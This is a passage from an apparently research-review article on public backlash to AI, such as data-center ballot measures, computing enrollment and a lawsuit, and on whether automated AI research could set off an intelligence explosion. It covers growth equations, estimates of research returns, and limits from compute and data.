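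| Approved zoning rules, public votes on projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved nonbinding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected nonbinding statements of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning, permitted uses or negotiating terms for data centers | 6 |
| Rejected an extra review for industrial projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

The count of 41 measures makes the opposition look somewhat wider than it was. Nine had no legal force, and four concerned pieces of land in one Ohio town, Wilmington. Ohio had 21 of the 41, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. But opposition in Ohio extended beyond the towns with measures, as 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

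Voters' reasons matched the ones people had given Gallup. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds anger over utility costs and pollution. The measures address the same concerns. Four Ohio towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Grove City, Ohio, will now hold a public vote on any project that needs more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

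Local limits on data centers would do little for someone afraid of superintelligence, because a company can train the same model in the next county. Some people may have voted for the limits anyway because they had no other chance to vote on AI.

Opposition can stop a project before any vote. In the US town of Nottingham, a developer withdrew a proposed data center after a backlash. In September, residents approved a 12-month moratorium by 1,335 votes to 143, according to WSHU's *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers* (2026). The ordinance lists public health, the watershed, land use and town finances as reasons. In July, New York State paused construction of new large data centers for a year, according to Mayo's *AI Data Centers* (2026). The North Dakota Legislature reports that lawmakers in 15 states introduced moratorium bills in the 2025–26 session.

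Belief in AGI may still have caused some of this backlash indirectly. Investors who expect AGI help pay for the data centers, and people who live nearby react to the noise and the bills, whether or not they have heard of AGI.

### Computing degrees

Undergraduate enrollment in US computer and information science programs fell by more than 12 percent in fall 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported by Business Standard in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Undergraduate enrollment fell 18 percent over two years, so the first-year decline was about 7 percent. Graduate enrollment fell 27 percent over the same two years. Most undergraduates enrolled each fall started in earlier years, so the number of new students must have dropped by much more than 12 percent, unless many existing students changed subjects.

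Undergraduate enrollment as a whole rose slightly. A student who expected AGI within two years would have reason to doubt nearly every degree that leads to office work, though one without a better plan might enroll anyway. The move away from computing fits better with the narrower belief that AI can now write code and companies need fewer beginners. Press reports give this explanation, but enrollment records don't include students' reasons. Technology companies may also be hiring less for reasons unrelated to AI. Many graduate computing students come from abroad, so visa policy could explain part of the larger fall in graduate enrollment.

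### A lawsuit to stop frontier AI

On November 12, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

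Fear of much more powerful AI explains this suit better than it explains the ballot measures. Lowering electricity bills doesn't require stopping work on future models, and an immediate halt makes most sense if the danger is close. But the plaintiffs may not share the companies' expectations about AGI. Whatever they believe, they can use a company's own warnings in court to suggest that it knew of a danger. The views of a few advocacy groups also don't reliably show what the wider public believes.

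### Whether news about AGI makes people more afraid

An experiment could test fairly directly whether reading about AGI or extinction changes people's anxiety and policy views. Researchers would randomly assign people to read either an article on one of those subjects or an unrelated article, then compare the two groups, ideally again some weeks later. Evidence of this kind is thin. Ordinary polls are a poor substitute because people who are already anxious may seek out more news about AI.

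When Annenberg considered both how much people had heard about AI and how much they had used it, only use predicted their outlook, and those who used AI more were less negative. If alarming news were a strong cause of worry, people who had heard more about AI should have been more negative. But "heard about AI" includes advertisements and email-writing tips as well as warnings about superintelligence, so this measure could hide a real effect of the warnings.

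Quinnipiac's polls offer another rough test of how the public responded to AI news. In March, 55 percent of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 53 percent in late September, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, Huang had declared that AGI had arrived, and warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news. Yet in the September poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. People may support strict limits on AI without expecting it to make their own lives worse.

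## The theory: when AI that improves AI would set off an explosion

Polls, prices and laws show how many people take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, but not whether one could happen. The argument that it could has four premises:

1. AI can do AI research.
2. Better AI does that research better.
3. Each improvement adds more research ability than the next improvement requires, although new ideas keep getting harder to find.
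4. Nothing else that research depends on, such as computing power, data or time, holds progress back.

Good left out the last two conditions when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because a machine that can design better machines satisfies only the first two. Cunningham and colleagues cite his sentence as an example of assuming that full automation is enough to cause an explosion. Even with full automation, progress could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough, or if an essential input ran short.

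As Chan and colleagues note, better computer chips run better design software, which helps engineers design the next chips. That loop has operated for decades without an explosion. People still did much of the work, and it took more and more of them to keep chips improving at the same pace.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

Economists often describe research with an equation based on a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much training compute to reach the same level of capability, and let E be research effort. Efficiency then improves at the rate

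dA/dt = E^a × A^(1−b)

The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a were 1, twice as many researchers would make discoveries twice as fast. It is usually lower because people duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = E^a / A^b

Suppose a is 0.75 and b is 0.5. If the staff stays the same size, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29 percent. The company has to keep hiring to hold the growth rate steady, and each doubling of research effort then yields 1.5 doublings of efficiency. This ratio, a/b, is called r, the returns to research effort.

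Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the AI becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Effort therefore grows in proportion to efficiency, or E = kA for some constant k, and

growth rate = k^a × A^(a−b)

With the same exponents, each doubling of efficiency now also doubles the AI workforce, without any hiring, and this multiplies the growth rate by 1.68. Ideas still get harder to find, as they did with human researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.71. The combined effect is a factor of 1.19, so progress speeds up. In general, it speeds up if a is larger than b, which means r is above 1.

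The weakest step is the assumption that effort grows in proportion to efficiency. The equation measures efficiency by the compute needed to train a model, but the number of copies depends on the compute needed to run one. Chan and colleagues say that more efficient training gives a company better AI researchers rather than more of them, and that treating the two as equivalent is potentially questionable. The assumption could also be too cautious, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. Ord says models of this kind describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards them as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter.

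### Doublings that get shorter or longer

If a − b is 0.25, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84, times as long as the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings, measured in lengths of the first, is

1 + 0.841 + 0.841² + 0.841³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.841) ≈ 6.3

If the first doubling takes six months, efficiency would therefore become infinite after about 38 months. If a − b is −0.25, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so progress slows but never stops. The table shows how long each gain would take if the first doubling took six months.

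| Gain in efficiency | a − b = 0.25 | a − b = 0 | a − b = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 16-fold | 19 months | 24 months | 32 months |
| 256-fold | 28 months | 48 months | 95 months |
| 4,096-fold | 33 months | 72 months | 222 months |
| About a million-fold | 37 months | 120 months | 983 months |

Accelerating and slowing progress look similar at first. The second doubling takes about five months if progress is accelerating and seven if it is slowing down, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. But a million-fold gain takes about three years in the first case and 82 in the second.

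Progress accelerates if and only if r is above 1, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between a and b, so an estimate of r alone is not enough to predict when an explosion would happen. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.25, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the last.

Every task takes some minimum amount of computation, so efficiency can't become infinite. Chan and colleagues accept that r must therefore eventually fall below 1, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. If only a 256-fold gain were left, the accelerating case would squeeze four years of progress at the original pace into 28 months, which is fast but hardly an explosion. Four more doublings after that would take less than five months instead of two years, and progress would then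 start to fit the phrase "years of advances in months".

Ord lists several other limits that could stop the improvement. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what other methods could do with the same chips. The starting system may also have flaws that it can't fix. An explosion could therefore end well before it produces the perfectly rational machine that some writers assume.

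### Why the time between generations matters

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps. A company finishes a better model, then uses it to help build the next one, which takes time. Ord calls this time the generation time. He proves that in this case capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the gains add up to infinity and the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.

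In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave the example of digital researchers who take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. This could not happen if every doubling took at least three months.

The accelerating case above produces a much smaller gain if better AI joins the research only once every three months instead of continuously. With a − b still at 0.25 and research starting at the same pace, the gain after 36 months is about 180-fold, compared with more than 200,000-fold under the continuous equation. Growth still speeds up, from 32 percent in the first three months to 98 percent in the last three, but the gain never becomes infinite.

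Ord's analysis gives several possible shapes of growth:

| How improvement depends on the present level, A | Resulting growth |
|---|---|
| The same amount each year | Straight line |
| In proportion to A | Exponential |
| In proportion to A × log A | Faster than any exponential, never infinite |
| In proportion to A^1.25 | Infinite at a finite date |
| In proportion to A^1.25, in steps of fixed length | Faster than any exponential, never infinite |

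The third shape could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grew, though it may look contrived. Once the steps are taken into account, Ord considers the default to be growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. He thinks a plausible path begins with exponential growth at the speed of human research. Growth would then accelerate as machines take over the research, settle into a much faster exponential when the generation time can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

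That path depends on how short the generations can get, and the main obstacle is that a large training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach a given level with less training. An AI can already rewrite the software around it in seconds, though Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Slow training is a good argument against infinite growth but a weaker one against an intelligence explosion in the looser sense, because four generations a year could still bring enormous changes if each were a big enough improvement.

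### The strength of a loop

In the simple model, AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies while people and machines share the research. They use elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another. If raising an input by 1 percent raises the output by half a percent, the elasticity is 0.5.

In their basic model, efficiency affects new discoveries in two ways. It affects them directly, because past progress makes the next idea easier or harder to find. It also raises AI capability, and more capable AI makes discoveries faster. To find the strength of a path, they multiply the elasticities along it, and then they add the paths together. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if

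(1 − b) + m × q > 1

Here *q* is the percentage gain in capability from one percent more efficiency, and *m* is the percentage gain in the pace of discovery from one percent more capability. The term 1 − *b* is the direct effect from the earlier equation. In the simple model, one percent more efficiency means one percent more AI researchers, who speed up discovery by *a* percent. The condition then becomes *a* > *b*, as before.

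The authors also rewrite the condition so that r appears in it:

r × u × q > 1

where u is the percentage gain in total research effort from one percent more capability. Suppose r is 1.5 and q is 1. If people still do most of the work and u is 0.4, the product is 0.6 and progress doesn't sustain its own acceleration. It would do so only if u rose above two thirds. A value of r above 1 is therefore not enough while AI makes only a small contribution to research. Even after the last human researcher leaves, u could stay below 1 if experiments needed computing power that wasn't growing.

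### Acceleration that stays narrow or stops early

An AI can keep this loop going without being good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The condition doesn't include broad capabilities, so AI could get better at AI research faster and faster while its usefulness in hospitals or law firms improved at an ordinary pace.

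Broad capabilities accelerate too only if they keep benefiting enough from better algorithms. Suppose the total strength of the loops is 1.2, so efficiency growth accelerates. If each 1 percent gain in efficiency reduces the response of broad capability to efficiency by 0.3 percent, the relevant sum is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so the growth of broad capability slows. This could happen if better algorithms were enough for tasks that a computer can check, while other tasks depended on scarce data.

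Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might leave AI worse than people at tasks where no program can judge the answer. Much recent progress comes from training AI on problems whose answers a program can verify. But a narrow system used to improve benchmark scores might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use, which would help with nearly everything.

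Acceleration can also be temporary. For example, training a model might take 100 units of computing, with 50 spent on a process that AI is good at improving and 50 on one that it can't improve. Making the first process ten times as efficient reduces the total to 55 units. Making it 100 times as efficient reduces the total only to 50.5, so the overall gain can never reach twofold. Progress from AI would come in a burst and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider such growth spurts very likely, because AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others. They expect larger gains in making models run faster, where checking results takes few resources, than in designing new architectures, where it takes many.

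A spurt could still turn into something longer if it made AI good enough to improve the other process too, because the 50 units that had been fixed would then start to shrink.

### The loop through the economy

So far the stock of chips has been fixed, but more capable AI also earns money, which buys more computing power. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built a general model of these loops, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. If extra output raises investment in compute and data proportionally, progress accelerates when

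(m × q) / b + v × t + (q × v × w) / b > 1

The first term is the research loop described earlier. In the second, each one percent gain in AI capability raises economic output by v percent. Spending the proceeds on training compute and data then raises capability by t percent for each one percent increase in those inputs. In the third, the proceeds go to compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, and each one percent increase in that compute speeds up discovery by w percent.

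Together, the loops can make progress accelerate even if each is too weak to do so alone. Suppose q and t are 1, m is 0.35, b is 0.5, v is 0.2 and w is 0.3. The three terms are then 0.70, 0.20 and 0.12. They add up to 1.02, which is enough for progress to accelerate. If AI raised output by half as much, the total would be 0.86, which is too low. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows why someone who doubts that software alone could set off an explosion might still expect one.

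Output in the equation can be a country's GDP or one company's revenue. A lab can buy more chips long before AI visibly affects GDP, and investors may pay for them before the lab earns the revenue.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5 percent automated. Physical limits rule out infinite growth, so the result mainly suggests how strongly modest automation elsewhere can reinforce the feedback loop in software research. The timing also depends on how quickly companies can turn money into chip factories.

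In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organization Forethought gave rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration. It put the chance at about 50 percent for software alone, 65 percent for improvements in chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These figures are judgments, but their order makes sense. A second chip factory can double production without anyone having a new idea, while a second team of researchers adds nothing if it repeats the first team's work. But factories take years to build, so chip production is also among the slowest of the loops.

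Trammell and Korinek conclude in a review of the economics that fully automated production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would bring faster growth sooner but might not cause it alone. An economic boom could therefore happen without an explosion in AI capabilities, and vice versa.

### Whether a million researchers could work together

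The usual objection is that ideas get harder to find. Fields from agriculture to drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same pace. The exponent b already accounts for this, and the reply is that AI could multiply researchers faster than any country has. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce by 100 within months or years. The US research population took seven decades to grow that much.

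The equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even with a workforce of that size. The economist Phil Trammell calls this implausible. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next.

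He therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can work usefully at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise the ceiling. If these tools improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the earlier condition holds. If they improve faster than technology in general but slower than the workforce, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without causing it to keep accelerating.

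New copies of an AI researcher can start with the same knowledge, without years of training. They can also share code and records, and presumably won't leave to found a competitor. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, and Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. The objection mainly casts doubt on forecasts of when that will happen.

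### Experiments, data and scale

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, a fixed stock of chips could prevent an explosion. More efficient algorithms don't necessarily solve this, because although each experiment needs less computing power, the company can also train a more powerful model on the same chips, and testing ideas for that model then takes larger experiments.

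The best reply is that experiments may not need to grow so much. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. It could also avoid wasting compute on bad ideas, or find improvements that need no experiment. But a method that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and want more data from companies.

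A related objection is that some improvements bring large gains only when a company trains with a lot of compute. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brings fairly small gains with little compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the company gets more compute.

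If real algorithms worked like this, an explosion from software alone would soon stop. But the formula is deliberately extreme, and a company with a very large data center may have plenty of gains left before it reaches the limit. It could also keep buying compute, so progress would continue at the pace of data center construction. The objection is strongest against forecasts that assume improvements discovered while compute was growing rapidly would have been just as useful on a fixed stock of chips.

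Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI that is better than they are. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering and better practice problems.

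AI can make some of its own data by attempting problems and learning which attempts succeed. This has worked well in mathematics and programming. AI research is promising too, because an AI can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved. In biology, checking an attempt may require an experiment that takes weeks. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to limit an explosion to fields where attempts can be checked quickly than to prevent it.

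### Work that resists automation

Some parts of research, such as judging which questions are worth pursuing, may be much harder to automate than others. If a tenth of the work must be done at human speed, research can become at most ten times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. If the share falls to 1 percent, the limit rises to 100 times. An explosion that keeps accelerating requires the human share to keep shrinking. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

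That result is reassuring for believers only if automation keeps advancing, and there is little evidence about which tasks will be automated last. But a bottleneck that prevents endless acceleration can still allow what most people mean by an intelligence explosion. If research topped out at ten times its current speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

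All these equations represent AI capability as a single level, which some researchers consider a mistake. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who work at Google, call the idea of one vast mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong". They expect the coming change to be "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with people. They see intelligence as "high-dimensional and relational", and think further progress will depend on building institutions in which people and AI systems cooperate, disagree and govern one another. As evidence, Evans and colleagues point out that advanced models reason more accurately when they internally simulate exchanges among several agents.

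This objection works well against the single mind that Good imagined, but less well against the recent models, in which research effort already comes from a large population of AI researchers. Those models also depend only on AI research ability, not on a measure of intelligence as a whole, so the fact that intelligence has many sides may just mean that the acceleration is narrow. The objection would be more serious if AI research itself depended on human institutions, because a company can't copy those or run them a thousand times faster. They would be another part of the work that is hard to automate.

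François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, sees intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new abilities, rather than as a collection of abilities. In Ord's summary of this 2019 view, efficiency is judged relative to the system's data, computing power and built-in knowledge. A system that scores well after practicing on millions of examples may therefore not be very intelligent. Algorithmic efficiency captures only part of this idea, because it counts computing power but not the number of examples the system needed. The loop could run for a long time without producing what Chollet would call intelligence, unless the AI systems doing the research also found ways to learn from fewer examples.

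Even people who agree on what to measure can disagree about whether it is accelerating. Chess programs have gained Elo points, the standard rating for players, at a fairly steady rate. But each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same improvement is exponential when measured in odds. Ord shows that switching between scales like these can't turn finite growth into infinite growth, but it can change whether growth looks faster than exponential.

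Some scales can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If a system makes fewer mistakes until it makes none, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its reliability merely rises to 100 percent. Ord compares this with METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on how long a task takes a person. An infinite time horizon would mean only that AI could do the kinds of computer work in the test without failing. The AI might still be unable to learn on the job, and another system might be much better at harder work.

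## Historical data: estimates of whether the conditions are met

Fully automated research speeds up only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Researchers can't observe r directly, but if algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

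For the US economy as a whole, r is far below 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho calculate in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15 percent, which gives an r of about 0.27. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his coauthors, who collected the data, had estimated 0.32, which means the country needed about three doublings of research effort to double productivity once. If AI research had a similarly low r, automating it would bring a burst of progress that soon faded.

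That figure is well known but uncertain. Productivity and research effort rose so closely together that 66 years of data tell us about as much about their separate effects as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research, as Bloom measured it, had no effect on productivity.

### Estimates for software and AI

Software seems to give better returns. The table shows 90 percent intervals for r from Erdil and colleagues and from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

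| Field | Erdil and colleagues | Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82–2.42 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46–3.67 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | – | 1.07–3.21 |
| Logic solvers | 1.28–6.90 | – |
| Linear programming | 0.25–3.10 | – |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three AI fields range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Taken at face value, they imply that an intelligence explosion is more likely than not once AI does all the research. But two of the three intervals include values well below 1, where progress would fade.

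The estimate is lower for computer chess, the field with the best data. Developers have updated the chess program Stockfish frequently since 2013, and its playing strength is easy to measure, so Erdil and colleagues could track its efficiency over time. For the AI fields, researchers have only an average growth rate. The estimated r for Stockfish was 0.825. Chess programs may be a poor guide to language models, but this result is a reason not to rely on the higher estimates.

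Research effort is hard to measure because it is unclear whose work to count. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers in each field. That leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models borrowed from computer vision. Adding all of computer vision would bring in thousands of papers that have nothing to do with language. The choice affects the estimate of r, because a narrow, young field grows faster than a broad one, and faster growth in effort lowers the estimate.

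They also tried a measure based on OpenAI alone. From 2022 to 2025, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute accounts for two thirds of the research budget, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew about threefold a year, which implies an r of roughly 0.95. This measure leaves out the ideas OpenAI uses from universities and competitors. Including academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, would raise r.

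Efficiency is also hard to measure. Analysts usually compare models that reached the same test score at different dates and ask how much less training compute the later ones needed. But companies rarely disclose their compute, and tests go out of date within a few years. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho lists central estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. One comparison gave an absurd 30,000-fold. Ho's own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

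Most estimates of r assume threefold growth in efficiency, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson criticized as too conservative. Using tenfold growth instead would roughly double r, because ln(10) is 2.1 times ln(3). That correction assumes efficiency grew this quickly throughout the period in which the researchers were counted, but Ho thinks the pace may have picked up only recently.

### The projection of a tenfold speed-up

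Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to project how quickly an explosion might unfold. They average the two exponents behind r across the three fields, which gives 1.40 for a, the benefit of extra effort, and 1.01 for b, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and assume that the first takes 4.5 months:

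4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then efficiency would have grown several hundredfold.

The 17-month estimate depends on the separate values of a and b, which the data identify much less well than their ratio. A value of 1.40 for a means that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above 1 unrealistic. If a is 0.75 and r stays the same, the difference between the exponents falls to about 0.21. The tenfold speed-up then takes about 30 months and requires a 60,000-fold gain in efficiency, so progress is more likely to reach a physical limit first.

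The projection also combines two growth rates. A doubling every 4.5 months is more than sixfold growth a year, while the estimates of r assume threefold growth. At threefold growth, the first doubling takes 7.6 months, and the tenfold speed-up comes after about 29 months instead of 17. Using the faster rate throughout would raise r and bring the speed-up sooner.

Chan and colleagues also assume that AI does all the research, that neither compute nor data runs short, and, more doubtfully, that research effort grows in proportion to efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead uses separate elasticities for two effects of better technology: AI does more research with the same compute, and fewer tasks remain that only people can do. Its model also leaves out the possibility that experiments or training runs need more compute than a company has.

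The projection assumes that automated research would start at today's pace. This probably makes the projection too slow, because a company that suddenly had millions of capable AI researchers would presumably speed up at once.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

If a lab had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, the result would depend on whether careful thought can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) investigates this using AI companies' past responses to prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so a company that can easily substitute one for the other should have shifted heavily toward compute.

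They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and an explosion on a fixed stock of chips is possible as long as r is high enough. If σ is below 1, the chips eventually limit progress no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find over time, in which case human researchers could have caused one without AI.

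The data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the first version, σ is 2.58, so compute and researchers are strong substitutes. The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments nearly as large as the company's largest training runs. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. In this version, σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

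The first version has the better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression reversed its result. If the first version described research correctly, that addition should have made little difference. The first version is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They report qualitatively similar results in every variation they tried, but σ fell below the threshold, to 0.89, when they calculated compute prices differently.

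The second version has a worse problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong for that reason. The 2024 ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

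Ho and Whitfill consider a case between the two, with σ equal to 1. More researchers always help, but they help less if compute stays fixed. In this case, r multiplied by the share of the research budget that doesn't go to compute (about one third) has to exceed 1. Multiplying by that share reduces the central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Uncertainty about σ therefore matters more than the differences between the AI fields.

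A lab could settle much of this by randomly giving some teams more staff and others more compute, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents instead of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing but doubling both would achieve a lot, the pessimistic version is closer to the truth. Labs could also check how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, because the number of large experiments matters less if small ones are reliable.

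### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Compute may also explain much of the past progress that estimates of r attribute to researchers. The usual estimate that efficiency triples each year comes from a study that found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to reproduce that gain by training small models with and without the main inventions of those years.

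Most of the inventions gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains came to 21.7-fold, but making all the changes at once gave only 7.9-fold because their effects partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for inventions the researchers had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, nearly 300 times less than the figure they were trying to explain.

They then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM, an older kind of language model, to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, which was far less than the largest training runs used, gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage over the LSTM. A better balance between model size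 and the amount of training data multiplies this by 3.7, again mostly at large scale, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold.

This would lower r, which is proportional to the number of doublings in the gain. A 3,360-fold gain contains 81 percent as many doublings as a 22,000-fold gain, so the central estimate for language models would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. At the small scale of their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues put the whole gain at perhaps 20-fold, which would reduce r to about 0.6. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would be somewhere between these cases, because they would keep their existing data centers but could not count on larger ones.

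Whether efficiency appears to improve at all can depend on which design is used for comparison. One recent design, the mixture of experts, activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues assume that it halves the compute a transformer needs at any scale. Under that assumption, as companies train larger models of this kind, measured efficiency rises 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM but does not rise relative to an ordinary transformer.

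Still, the 352-fold figure is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to training runs roughly 100,000 times larger. The experiments also leave out better training data and everything invented since 2023, including most of the reinforcement learning behind recent models. Ho points out that AI improved a lot in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

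Cunningham and colleagues give another reason the pattern may not continue. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their employers kept building larger data centers. If the supply of chips were fixed, people or AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that work without more compute. This is plausible, but there is little evidence about how many such methods remain to be found.

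### How close AI research is to the threshold

All these estimates concern a future in which AI does the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. Their condition, in the notation of the previous section, is

r × u × q > 1

They set r at 1, because efficiency and research effort both seemed to be tripling each year. For q, the response of capability to efficiency, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. On this scale q is about 6.5, so a model trained with ten times as much compute scores about 15 points higher. They assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency raises the score by the same amount. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, two points above Anthropic's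 Claude Fable 5.1.

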